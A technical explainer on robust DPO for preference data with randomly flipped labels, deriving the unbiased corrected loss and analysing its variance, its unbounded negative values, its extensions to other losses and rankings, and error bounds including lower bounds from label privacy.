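Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(m). At ε = 0.2, the recorded label has weight 1.33 and its reverse has weight −0.33, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in cDPO. The proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model or any property of the logistic loss, but it requires a policy fixed before the labels were drawn. Training breaks that condition because the trained policy depends on the labels.

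In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues published this construction for two classes with separate flip rates. Their formula reduces to the one above when the rates are equal. They credit Guillaume Stempfel and Liva Ralaivola with a 2009 version for the hinge loss. Nagarajan Natarajan also co-wrote the rDPO paper.

Chowdhury and colleagues motivate the loss differently, by looking for a score for each answer that keeps the log-odds between the two answers the same with and without flips. They propose σ(m)^(1−ε)/σ(−m)^ε. The negative logarithm of this score, divided by 1 − 2ε, is the rDPO loss. But any other number in place of ε in the exponents would also satisfy the log-odds condition, so the averaging argument is needed to determine the correction.

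### The DPO loss with a bonus for large margins

For the logistic loss the formula simplifies, because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Substituting this gives

ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

Conservative DPO adds ε to the standard DPO loss for each unit of margin, whereas rDPO subtracts ε/(1 − 2ε). The amount rDPO subtracts per unit is 0.125 at a 10% flip rate, 0.33 at 20%, 0.75 at 30% and 2 at 40%.

rDPO is therefore label smoothing with a negative weight. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, work this out for classification. In their notation, smoothing at rate r gives each of two classes an extra weight of r/2, and the unbiased correction corresponds to r = −2ε/(1 − 2ε), or −0.67 at a 20% flip rate. A negative weight on the other class penalizes the model for giving that class any probability, beyond what the recorded label already does.

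The two losses are easy to confuse because they differ mainly in a sign. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes the rDPO loss with a plus sign and compares ε to a smoothing factor. Implementing that formula would give cDPO. Hugging Face's TRL library can cause the same confusion, because users enter the flip rate for rDPO in the setting named "label smoothing", and the sign reverses only if they choose the "robust" loss type.

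To find where training settles on a pair with many labels, take the derivative of the average loss with respect to the margin in favour of y₁. If y₁ wins a share q of the recorded labels, the derivative is

σ(m) − q − ε(2q − 1)/(1 − 2ε).

Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This is the inversion formula for the clean probability, so the target is exactly p. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed share is 0.74, and the optimal margin is 2.20 under rDPO, which matches the clean margin, compared with 1.05 under DPO and 0.59 under cDPO.

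*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows this in a simulation of a linear model whose true parameters are known. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, and each method tuned on clean validation data, the average error in the estimated parameter vector was 63% of the true vector's length for DPO and 41% for rDPO. The error in direction was the same for both methods to three decimals, so rDPO corrected the strength of the preferences without changing their pattern. This is expected when the features are distributed symmetrically, because random flips then shrink the estimate without changing its direction.

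### What happens to each label

Chowdhury and colleagues show that a label's gradient weight under rDPO is its DPO weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε). The table adds rDPO to the earlier comparison of DPO and cDPO, again with ε = 0.2 and a policy that favours the better answer by a margin of 1. The clean label also marks that answer as better, so the average push towards it is 0.8 times the weight of a correct label minus 0.2 times the weight of a flipped one.

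| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient weight | σ(−m) | σ(−m) − ε | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) |
| Correct label (m = 1) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Flipped label (m = −1) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Average push toward the better answer | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.27 |

Without flips, DPO's push would be 0.27, which equals rDPO's average push on the flipped data. On that same data, DPO's average push is only a quarter as large, and cDPO is already reducing the margin on average.

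rDPO doesn't get there by identifying flipped labels or playing them down. A flipped label has more weight under rDPO than under the other two losses, and Chowdhury and colleagues say plainly that rDPO updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction on such labels. Every label gains the same extra weight, ε/(1 − 2ε), and correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the extra weight adds up to a net push of ε in the right direction. The correction works on the total and makes individual mistakes worse. It depends on having enough labels that bear on the same parameters for the mistakes to cancel.

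### Correcting the label instead of the loss

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write the same loss in a way that makes the cancellation easier to see. Fix an order for the two answers, and let z be 1 if the recorded label favours y₁ and 0 otherwise. If m is now the margin in favour of y₁, the DPO loss is

log(1 + e^m) − zm.

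The label appears only in the last term, multiplied by the margin. An unbiased estimate of the clean label can therefore take its place, and the loss stays unbiased. That estimate is

z′ = (z − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which shifts the recorded label by the flip rate and stretches the result. At ε = 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. If the clean label is 1, the average of z′ is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and if it is 0, the average is 0. Substituting z′ for z gives the rDPO loss exactly.

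This is the estimator from Warner's randomized response survey, applied to one label at a time. Zhou and colleagues arrived at it through work on privacy, where a randomizer deliberately flips each annotator's label with probability 1/(e^s + 1). Here s is the privacy parameter, and a smaller s means more privacy. Setting s = 1 flips 27% of labels. Zhou and colleagues call this parameter ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues use for a different quantity. Privacy is also the only application where the learner can know the flip rate exactly, because the designer of the randomizer chooses it.

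Stretched labels are no longer probabilities. A label of 1.33 is fine as one term in a large average, but a policy can't give an answer a 133% chance of being preferred.

### The price in variance

The corrected loss has the right average but varies more from label to label. Take a pair whose clean label has margin m. When the label survives, the rDPO loss is ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), and when it flips, the loss is larger by m/(1 − 2ε). The variance is therefore

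ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)².

The same calculation gives a variance of ε(1 − ε)m² for plain DPO and ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)²m² for cDPO. Relative to plain DPO, cDPO multiplies the standard deviation caused by flips by 1 − 2ε, while rDPO divides it by that factor. rDPO's variance is therefore 2.8 times DPO's at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead state the variance for the loss without its division by 1 − 2ε, where it is ε(1 − ε)m² and therefore at most m²/4 at any flip rate. Omitting the division is legitimate because it doesn't change which policy minimizes the loss, but it also multiplies the loss's average by 1 − 2ε. As ε approaches one half, that average shrinks to zero while the variance approaches its maximum. The version with the division shows the trade-off more clearly, because its average stays fixed while its variance grows without limit.

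The variance also depends on the margin. It is zero at the start of training, when m = 0, and grows with the square of the margin, so the loss is noisiest on the pairs where the policy is most confident. The variance of the gradient on a pair is q(1 − q)/(1 − 2ε)², whatever the margin. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, that is 0.53, about six times the 0.09 for clean labels. The next section explains how this extra variance affects the error of the trained policy.

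### A loss with no lower limit

The loss on a single label rewards larger margins without limit. As m grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling. At ε = 0.2, the loss is 0.69 at m = 0, where training starts, crosses zero at about m = 0.97, and falls to −0.95 at m = 3 and −3.3 at m = 10.

When a pair has one label, plain DPO also has its minimum at an infinite margin, but training approaches it slowly because the gradient weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin m grows. The weight in rDPO never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε). If a single margin could move freely, 100 gradient steps of size 1 would take it to about 4.6 under DPO and about 35 under rDPO at ε = 0.2.

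Collecting more labels per pair makes an unbounded loss less common but does not rule it out. The inversion formula gives a probability above 1 whenever an answer wins more than a share 1 − ε of its recorded comparisons, and the average loss on that pair then has no lower limit. With p = 0.9, ε = 0.2 and ten labels per pair, this happens on the 22% of pairs where the better answer wins nine or ten times. On another 27% it wins exactly eight, so the formula gives a probability of 1 and the loss has a lower limit but no finite best margin. With 100 labels, the loss is still unbounded on 7% of pairs.

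A similar threshold applies to a whole dataset with one label per pair. Suppose the policy agrees with a share a of the recorded labels and all its margins have the same large size M. The average rDPO loss is then close to

M(1 − ε − a)/(1 − 2ε).

If clean labels always favour the better answer, a policy that ranks every pair correctly agrees with a fraction 1 − ε of the labels, and its average loss is close to zero. A policy that has memorized every label, including the flipped ones, has an average loss of −εM/(1 − 2ε), or −3.3 at M = 10 and ε = 0.2. The training loss is therefore lower for the memorizing policy, and the gap is wider than under plain DPO, where the correct policy would average 2 and the memorizing policy 0.

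This suggests a check that takes little compute during training. The clean loss that rDPO estimates is never negative, so an average training loss well below zero means the policy is fitting flipped labels or the assumed flip rate is too high. The same problems may be present if the policy agrees with more than a fraction 1 − ε of the recorded labels.

This problem has come up repeatedly in research on other kinds of imperfect labels. *SIGUA* (2018) notes that the unbiased correction for label noise leads to negative losses and overfitting when the model is as flexible as a deep network. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023), which studies labels that name a class an example does *not* belong to, found that overfitting often began almost as soon as the training loss turned negative. The timing fits the explanation above, but the paper presents the link to the negative terms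 as a conjecture.

Wei and colleagues measured the runaway on Waveform, a small two-class dataset. Ordinary training on clean labels reached an average loss of 0.18. When they flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels and applied the matching correction, the average corrected loss was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.19, close to the clean value, as expected of an unbiased loss. When they corrected for more flips than the labels contained, the loss fell far below zero. It reached −37 with the correction for 10% flips on clean labels, and about −62,000 with the correction for 30% on labels with 10% flips. So the loss is well behaved if the rate is right and the model can't memorize the flips, but a large network can memorize them even when the rate is right.

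One remedy is to stop the loss from going negative. *SIGUA* describes a version that replaces negative values with zero, so that labels already fitted past that point no longer contribute. A more aggressive version reverses their gradient instead. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) applies a function such as the absolute value to each term that could turn negative, and proves that the resulting estimate is biased but converges to the correct value as the amount of data grows.

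Where a developer applies such a limit matters for preferences. If they set the rDPO loss to zero whenever it turned negative on an individual label, correct labels would stop raising the margin at 0.97 for ε = 0.2, while flipped labels would keep lowering it. That is below cDPO's stopping point of 1.39, and the limit would discard the negative values that keep the average unbiased. Limiting the average over a large batch would leave the correction intact until the average itself turned negative.

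Wei and colleagues instead suggest training with the ordinary loss for a while, then switching to the negative weight. Networks tend to learn the correctly labelled examples first, so by the switch the model is confident mostly about patterns it got right, and the push towards larger margins does less harm. They tested this on the image dataset CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels randomized, keeping the better result of this schedule and direct training. Accuracy was 48.0% without smoothing, 54.3% with the best positive weight and 58.4% with a negative weight.

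These gains are weak evidence that unbiasedness itself helps. The best smoothing rate was −4, but their formula gives an unbiased correction of about −0.7 if no smoothing is best on clean data. Lukasik and colleagues found that positive smoothing also worked best at rates well above the noise rate. In both cases, something besides cancelling the flips seems to contribute.

The forward correction, which is maximum likelihood with the flips built into the model, also has p as its target, and its loss is never negative. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) notes that earlier classification experiments favoured the forward correction over the unbiased one, possibly because it is easier to optimize.

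### Why the theory doesn't run into this

The guarantees for rDPO rely on assumptions that rule out this problem. Chowdhury and colleagues write the policy's probability for an answer as proportional to exp(f(x, y)), where f has trainable parameters, and assume that f stays between −A and A for all allowed parameters. The margin is β times a combination of four such values, two from the policy and two from the reference, so it can't exceed 4βA. The loss on a label therefore can't fall below −4εβA/(1 − 2ε). Zhou and colleagues rule out the problem by searching only among parameter vectors of limited length.

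Besides the limit, the theory needs labels to share parameters. If each pair had its own free margin, a single label would push that margin to the limit, whether the label was right or wrong. The theory's clearest results are for log-linear policies, where f is a weighted sum of d fixed features. With many more labels than features, a flipped label affects the same d weights as thousands of correct ones, and the best weights normally lie inside the limit. The corrected loss is as easy to minimize as DPO's, because the correction is linear in the margin and so changes the slope of the loss but not its curvature.

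Natarajan and colleagues bound the largest gap between the average corrected loss on the data and its true value, over all predictors the learner might choose. The bound is proportional to the steepest slope of the corrected loss, which grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), times a measure of the predictors' flexibility, which is how well they can match random labels. For a model that can memorize random labels, this measure doesn't shrink with more data, and the bound is almost uninformative. The corrected loss can therefore be unbiased for each fixed policy without being safe to minimize.

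Language models are much closer to the flexible case. Ordinary training doesn't enforce any limit A. Parameters are finite after a finite number of steps, so some limit always holds after the fact. But the error bound divides by the slope of σ at the largest allowed margin, so a large limit makes the bound nearly useless. Raising that margin from 2 to 10 makes the bound about 2,300 times looser. For neural policies, the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues also contains a term that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, as they acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that their loss applies to general policies but their guarantees don't.

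In practice, rDPO's margins, like DPO's, probably stay finite because training stops early. rDPO relies on this more heavily because its gradient doesn't vanish.

### Reward models, other losses and rankings

The averaging proof works for any loss on a binary label, so the same formula corrects other methods. The simplest case is a separate reward model, as in older pipelines. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the margin with the difference between the two predicted rewards and leave everything else unchanged. This loss also has no lower limit, which inflates the scale of the rewards. The reinforcement learning that follows balances reward against the KL penalty, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β.

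With the squared loss of IPO, (m − 1/2)² in terms of the margin, the correction turns out to be harmless. Expanding the squares gives

(m − 1/(2(1 − 2ε)))² + a constant.

At ε = 0.2, this is ordinary IPO with its target moved from 0.5 to 0.83, so the unbiased correction is the same rescaling of β that undoes the effect of flips on IPO's optimal policy. Even on a single label, the loss reaches its minimum of −0.44 at a finite margin, so minimizing it doesn't push the margin toward infinity.

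SLiC's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), fares worse. It is normally flat once the margin reaches 1, so training has no reason to raise the margin further. After correction at ε = 0.2, the loss keeps falling beyond 1 with a slope of −1/3, which removes that stopping point. The corrected loss is also no longer convex, because its slope steepens from −1.33 to −1.67 as the margin rises past −1. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected loss stays convex if the curvature of the original is the same at m and −m. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition, but the hinge loss doesn't. For linear classifiers, they prove that minimizing the largest convex function lying below the corrected hinge loss is nearly as good, but they add that this function is hard to compute in general. For a neural policy, the training problem isn't convex anyway, so the missing stopping point is the more serious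 problem.

Chowdhury and colleagues also expect similar guarantees for other models of choice, such as the probit model, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal distribution. Unbiasedness carries over, but the probit loss fails the curvature condition, and at ε = 0.2 the corrected version is already concave at a margin of 2. It then falls roughly with the square of the margin, much faster than the rDPO loss, so guarantees would depend more on a bound on the margins.

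Their last extension covers rankings of K answers. The Plackett-Luce model generalizes Bradley-Terry by choosing the top answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then the next from those that remain, and so on. Let N be the number of possible rankings, which is K! if all orders are allowed. With probability ε, noise replaces the clean ranking with one of the other N − 1, each equally likely. If L is the loss on the recorded ranking and S is the sum of the losses on all the others, the unbiased loss is

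[(N − 1 − ε)L − εS] / [(1 − ε)N − 1].

For two answers, N = 2 and this is the rDPO loss. For three answers and ε = 0.2, the recorded ranking has weight 1.26 and each of the other five has weight −0.05. The correction is smaller than for pairs because errors are spread over five other rankings rather than one. Computing S term by term soon takes a lot of compute, since there are 120 rankings for five answers and 40,320 for eight.

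The noise model is harder to accept for rankings than for pairs. It makes a complete reversal as likely as a swap of two neighbours, but a tired annotator is surely more likely to swap two similar answers. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) gives a more general formula that allows errors to have different probabilities. It puts the probability of every possible error in a matrix and multiplies the losses by the inverse of that matrix. The resulting loss is unbiased for any pattern of errors, as long as the inverse exists. For rankings, somebody would have to supply the matrix, which has 576 entries for just four answers.

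## How does the error grow with the flip rate?

The robust DPO (rDPO) loss equals the clean-label loss on average but is noisier, so a policy trained on n flipped labels is less accurate than one trained on n clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues proved the first bound on the difference. The error in the policy's parameters grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, so reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training without flips.

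### The bound and its assumptions

The result is cleanest for a log-linear policy, whose answer probabilities are proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), with d fixed features φ(x, y) and d trainable weights θ. In a language model, φ could be the output of the network without its last layer, and θ the weights of that layer. The analysis also assumes that:

- some weights θ_opt give exactly the optimal policy, and some weights θ_ref give the reference policy;
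- features and weights are bounded, so that no margin can exceed a limit M;
- the learner knows ε;
- the answers in each pair come from the reference policy, and the pairs between them vary in every direction of the feature space, which is the coverage condition.

Write v for the difference in features between the two answers of a pair. The margin is then β(θ − θ_ref)·v. If θ̂ stands for the weights that minimize the rDPO loss on n labels, then with high probability

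‖θ̂ − θ_opt‖ ≤ (C / (γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n).

C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the allowed margins, which is 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)) and at most 1/4. The double bars measure the error as the root mean square, over the training pairs, of the difference in weights multiplied by v.

Multiplying that quantity by β turns it into an error in margins. The typical error in the margins of the training pairs is therefore at most C/(γ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n), which depends on β only through M.

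### Why the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε)

The proof compares the slope that random labels add to the loss with the loss's curvature. It uses the rDPO loss without the division by 1 − 2ε, since removing it doesn't change where the loss is minimized.

At the true weights, the policy's implied preference probability equals p. The gradient from a recorded label for y₁ then pushes the margin up with weight 1 − q, and the gradient from a recorded label for y₂ pushes it down with weight q. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, these weights are 0.26 and 0.74. Since 74% of recorded labels favour y₁, the average push is 0.74 × 0.26 − 0.26 × 0.74 = 0. The same cancellation happens for every pair, so the gradient at the true weights is only sampling error. No label has a weight above 1, so after n labels this error is of order 1/√n in each direction and √(d/n) over all d directions.

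This loss adds a share 1 − ε of DPO's curvature and subtracts a share ε, so its curvature on a pair is (1 − 2ε)σ′(m), where σ′ is the slope of σ. Since σ′(m) is at least γ, the curvature is at least (1 − 2ε)γ. A random tilt in the loss moves the minimum by roughly the size of the tilt divided by the curvature. We get the bound by dividing the size of the tilt, √(d/n), by (1 − 2ε)γ, and then by β to convert from margins to weights.

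Plain DPO has no such guarantee on flipped labels because its margins converge to the wrong values. It can still be more accurate than rDPO when there are few labels. On a single pair with p = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, DPO's margin ends up 0.16 too low no matter how many labels the pair has. rDPO's margin has no lasting error, but its variance is about three times as large. By the usual large-sample approximation, rDPO has the smaller mean squared error only after about 290 labels. In a model with shared weights, which method is more accurate depends very roughly on the number of labels per feature.

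Nobody can minimize the loss exactly on a large model, and developers often go through the data only once. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) studies the same corrected loss for reward models and shows that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent is enough to get the same dependence on ε and n. Unlike ordinary training, this version of gradient descent moves the parameters back within the allowed limit whenever a step takes them outside it.

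### The cost in labels

Since the error shrinks as 1/√n, undoing a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) takes the square of that factor in extra labels.

| Flip rate ε | Error multiplied by | Labels multiplied by | Labels to match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.20 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 27,800 |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 62,500 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

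A set of n labels with flip rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)²n clean ones. If careful annotators have a 10% flip rate and hurried ones have 30%, a developer should be willing to pay up to four times as much for a careful label. Halving a low flip rate helps much less, since going from 10% to 5% reduces the number of labels needed by about a fifth.

These figures compare one upper bound with another. Both bounds use the worst-case slope γ, which makes the bound for clean labels looser than the bound for flipped ones, so flipped labels can increase the true error by much more than the table shows.

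### Near-certain preferences lose the most

Fisher information gives a sharper comparison. It measures how much one label reveals about a margin, and no unbiased estimate from n labels can have a variance below 1 divided by n times the information. A clean label on a pair carries information p(1 − p). With flips, the recorded label changes less when the margin changes, and the information falls to

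(1 − 2ε)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)).

The ratio of the two is the number of flipped labels that replace one clean label on that pair:

1 + ε(1 − ε) / ((1 − 2ε)² p(1 − p)).

| Clean probability p | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 33 |
| 0.90 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 15 | 46 | 134 | 607 |

The top row, for evenly matched answers, repeats the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² from the earlier table, which is the smallest increase in the number of labels needed at each flip rate. When the better answer is preferred 99% of the time (p = 0.99), a 10% flip rate multiplies the number needed by 15. The size of the reward gap has to be estimated from how often labels favour the worse answer, which is 1% of the time without flips. With 10% of labels flipped, 10.8% favour the worse answer, and 92% of those are flips.

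rDPO can do worse than this limit when pairs share weights, because it doesn't allow for the difference between close and lopsided pairs. Take a policy with one feature. In half of the comparisons the true margin is 1, and in the other half the feature difference is four times as large and the margin is 4. At ε = 0.2, large-sample theory gives rDPO about 17 times as many labels to match plain DPO on clean data. The forward correction needs about 7 times as many. It reaches the limit by giving the lopsided pairs an eighth of the weight it gives the close ones, per unit of feature difference. This may be another reason why the forward correction did better than the unbiased loss in earlier classification experiments.

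### From weights to reward

A developer cares more about the quality of the answers than about the weights. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore take three steps to convert the error in the weights into a suboptimality gap, which is the expected true reward of the optimal policy minus that of the learned policy.

First, if no reward exceeds r_max, two policies differ in expected reward by at most r_max times the total variation distance between them. This distance is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers. Second, Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. Third, for log-linear policies, the KL divergence is half the variance of (θ̂ − θ_opt)·φ(x, y), with answers sampled from some policy between the two.

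The last step leaves a mismatch. The bound on the weights measures error on pairs from the reference policy, while the variance concerns answers from another policy. The relative condition number κ covers the difference. For each direction in feature space, divide the variance of the features under some policy by their variance under the reference policy. κ is the largest value this ratio can take over all directions and all allowed policies. The resulting bound on the gap is of order

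(r_max √κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n).

Suppose one feature records whether an answer contains code, and the reference policy includes code in 1% of its answers. The feature's variance is 0.0099 under the reference policy and 0.25 under a policy that includes code half the time, so κ is at least 25. This weak coverage multiplies the number of labels needed by 25, as much as a flip rate of 40% does. If the reference policy never included code, κ would be infinite, and no number of labels would give a guarantee.

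κ tends to grow with the number of features, d, even with good coverage. Chowdhury and colleagues expect it to be of order d in favourable cases, and the number of labels the bound requires then grows as d². For 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a language model, d² is about 17 million before including the other factors. The bound is therefore more useful for its dependence on ε than for predicting how many labels a project needs.

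This gap can also be negative when the learned policy exaggerates every preference. The optimal policy maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, but the gap counts only reward. The learned policy can therefore earn more reward than the optimal one by drifting further from the reference.

DPO needs broader coverage than a pipeline with a separate reward model, a difference Zhou and colleagues attribute to pessimism. A pessimistic learner rates each policy by the least favourable reward function in a plausible set, then picks the policy with the highest rating. Policies that depend on poorly covered answers get low ratings, so the data only have to cover the target policy. DPO doesn't account for uncertainty in a comparable way, and its bound uses the worst κ over all policies in the class. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that standard DPO can't avoid this broader coverage requirement. Flips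 affect the pessimistic method by widening the set of plausible reward functions, whose width grows as 1/(1 − 2ε).

### Two analyses of the same algorithm

In the 2024 analysis, the bound of order 1/√n holds only if the training pairs cover every direction. In the general case, Chowdhury and colleagues add a second term of order √κ · (d/n)^(1/4). Reducing this term to a tenth of its size takes 10,000 times as many labels, compared with 100 times as many for a term of order 1/√n.

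The extra term comes from the difference between the pairs in the dataset and the reference policy's answers in general. A finite sample may show too little variation in some direction, so the proof adds a small amount λ to the measured variance in every direction. λ has to exceed the sampling error, which the proof takes to be about √(d/n) in every direction. But adding λ increases the bound on the weights' error by a term proportional to √λ, which is proportional to (d/n)^(1/4) when λ is about √(d/n).

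That term doesn't depend on the flip rate ε, and it dominates the bound as n grows. So in the general case, the 2024 result can't show how the error grows with the flip rate.

Zhou and colleagues remove the term without changing the algorithm. They first show that the problem is ordinary logistic regression. Under the assumptions above, a clean label favours y₁ with probability σ(w·v), where w = β(θ_opt − θ_ref). A learner can estimate w from the feature differences and corrected labels, then recover the policy's weights by dividing by β and adding θ_ref. For log-linear policies this estimate is the same as rDPO's, so any bound for logistic regression on flipped labels also applies to rDPO.

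They then use a different result about sampling error. In a direction where the features hardly vary, the sample can't misstate their variance by much in absolute terms. Comparing the two variances as a ratio takes this into account, and λ only has to be of order d/n, up to a logarithm. With 100 features and a million labels, √λ falls from about 0.1 to about 0.01. The whole bound is then of order

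(B√κ / (γ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n),

where B limits the length of the weight vector. Up to logarithms, the 1/√n rate now holds even when the sample misses some directions, as long as the reference policy covers them.

Under this reduction, β doesn't affect how accurately n labels determine w, because w describes people's preferences, which are the same whatever β the developer picks. β does change the effect of an error in w, since dividing by β = 0.1 makes the error ten times larger in the policy's log-odds. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the error in the weights scales as e^β/β, and take this as a reason to tune β carefully, but their calculation holds the limits on the weights fixed as β changes.

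### Neural policies

For neural policies, the term in the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues that more labels don't reduce is, even with λ = 0, a constant times

B · √(α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B).

α₁ limits the size of the network's gradient with respect to its parameters, and α₂ limits how quickly that gradient changes as the parameters move. A log-linear policy has α₂ = 0, so the term disappears. For any other policy it remains, and it grows with the flip rate.

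The term is large for realistic settings. Even with γ at its maximum of 1/4, β = 0.1 multiplies α₂ by 40, and a 20% flip rate raises this to 67. B already limits how far the weights can be from zero, so a bound several times larger than B is useless. The guarantee is informative only for networks that behave almost like linear models throughout training.

More data may help neural policies more than the bound suggests. The term comes from the network's curvature, which the loss multiplies by the same label weights that average to zero at the true parameters. The proof replaces this product with its worst possible value everywhere, so it doesn't use the fact that the weights average to zero. Near the true parameters, the product should shrink as labels accumulate. Further away, this analysis doesn't rule out other minima where training could stop.

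### When the flip rate is known exactly

Research on privacy shows that no method can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)². The bounds so far don't establish this, because each is an upper limit on the error of one method.

The relevant setting is randomized response for label privacy, where the learner knows the flip rate. The privacy parameter s limits how much a recorded label can reveal: no recorded label may be more than e^s times as likely under one real choice as under the other. Randomized response meets this standard with

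ε = 1/(1 + e^s), or equivalently s = log((1 − ε)/ε).

| Privacy parameter s | Flip rate | Labels multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 17 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.2 |

The 2023 paper by Chowdhury and colleagues proves a minimax lower bound for this setting, meaning that for every method there is some true reward function on which it does at least this badly. They consider rewards that are weighted sums of d features. When each label becomes private before the learner sees it and n is large enough, the expected squared error in the weights is at least a constant times

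d/n + d/((e^s − 1)² n).

The first part is the error of learning from any comparisons, and the second is the error added by privacy. Since e^s − 1 = (1 − 2ε)/ε, the sum equals (d/n) · (1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²). The second factor is at least a fifth of 1/(1 − 2ε)² at every flip rate. The sample requirement in the earlier table is therefore unavoidable, up to constant factors.

The argument holds whether software or a tired annotator flips the labels, because the learner receives data with the same distribution either way. The lower bound also applies when the learner doesn't know ε, since a learner who knows ε could ignore it.

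The proof turns estimation into a problem of telling similar reward functions apart. Suppose one function implies that y₁ wins 50% of clean comparisons and another implies 52%. With a flip rate of 40%, the recorded shares are 50% and 50.4%, so the difference is five times smaller. The number of labels needed to tell the functions apart grows as one over the square of this difference, so it rises by a factor of 25. Chowdhury and colleagues construct a large set of reward functions that are this hard to tell apart, and show that any accurate estimator would have to tell them apart.

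The same paper's guarantee for the forward correction holds only when s is greater than the largest allowed margin, which means that flips must be rarer than the rarest clean vote. If clean probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, for instance, the flip rate must be below 10%. The proof requires a loss that curves upward everywhere, but the forward loss on one label curves downward once the recorded answer trails by more than s/2, so the condition looks too lenient.

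The restriction turned out to belong to the proof. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, combine the forward correction with pessimism and prove a bound at every flip rate below one half. They also measure the gap differently, by reward minus the KL penalty, which is the quantity that the optimal policy actually maximizes. Near a maximum, a small error in the policy costs an amount proportional to its square. Their gap therefore shrinks as

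1/((1 − 2ε)² n)

instead of 1/((1 − 2ε)√n). The number of clean labels that n flipped ones are worth is the same in both results, (1 − 2ε)²n.

Wu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the gap itself, whereas earlier work had bounded only the error in the weights. This bound has the same dependence on n and, for s up to 1 (flip rates of at least 27%), on the flip rate. It also grows with the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's. Every method that learns from a fixed dataset therefore needs some coverage, because the best answers rarely appear in comparisons if the reference policy rarely gives them.

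They tested the method on 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful assistants, using a model with a billion parameters. By the formula above, these comparisons are worth about 97 clean ones at s = 0.1, 2,300 at s = 0.5 and 22,500 at s = 2. The trained models' win rates on the test set were 53.0%, 55.4% and 60.7%, compared with 53.8% for the starting model. Win rates rose with s, as expected, and training at s = 0.1 made no visible difference. Plain DPO on clean labels reached 70.4%, but it also skips the reward model and the pessimism, so flips explain only part of the gap between it and the s = 2 model.

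Privacy adds less error if annotators trust whoever collects their labels, because the collector can then train on clean labels and add random noise once, to the loss. The 2023 paper by Chowdhury and colleagues shows that the added error is then of order 1/(sn), compared with about 1/(s√n) for randomized response at small s. With 10,000 labels, the first is a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants and the number of features. In the paper's simulations with up to 10,000 comparisons, adding noise to the loss gave a smaller error than randomized response but a larger one than training without privacy.

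Asking annotators to pick the best of several answers, instead of the better of two, increases the error from randomized response at the same level of privacy, because a private label must be nearly as likely to name any one answer as any other. For K answers, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in the error becomes (e^s + K − 1)/(e^s − 1). At s = 1 this is 2.2 for two answers, 3.3 for four and 6.8 for ten. A choice among ten answers also gives more information than a choice between two, so the larger factor alone doesn't determine which kind of question is better.

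### The exponential factor

The upper and lower bounds on the error depend on d, n and ε in the same way, but only the upper bounds contain the factor 1/γ = 2 + e^M + e^(−M), which grows exponentially with the largest allowed margin, M. The number of labels the upper bounds require grows with the square of this factor, so raising M from 2 to 10 multiplies that number by more than five million.

Zhou and colleagues report that nearly all results on learning from preferences contain this factor, and attribute it to the shape of the logistic function σ. When the reward gap is large, σ is almost flat, so large changes in the gap barely change how people vote.

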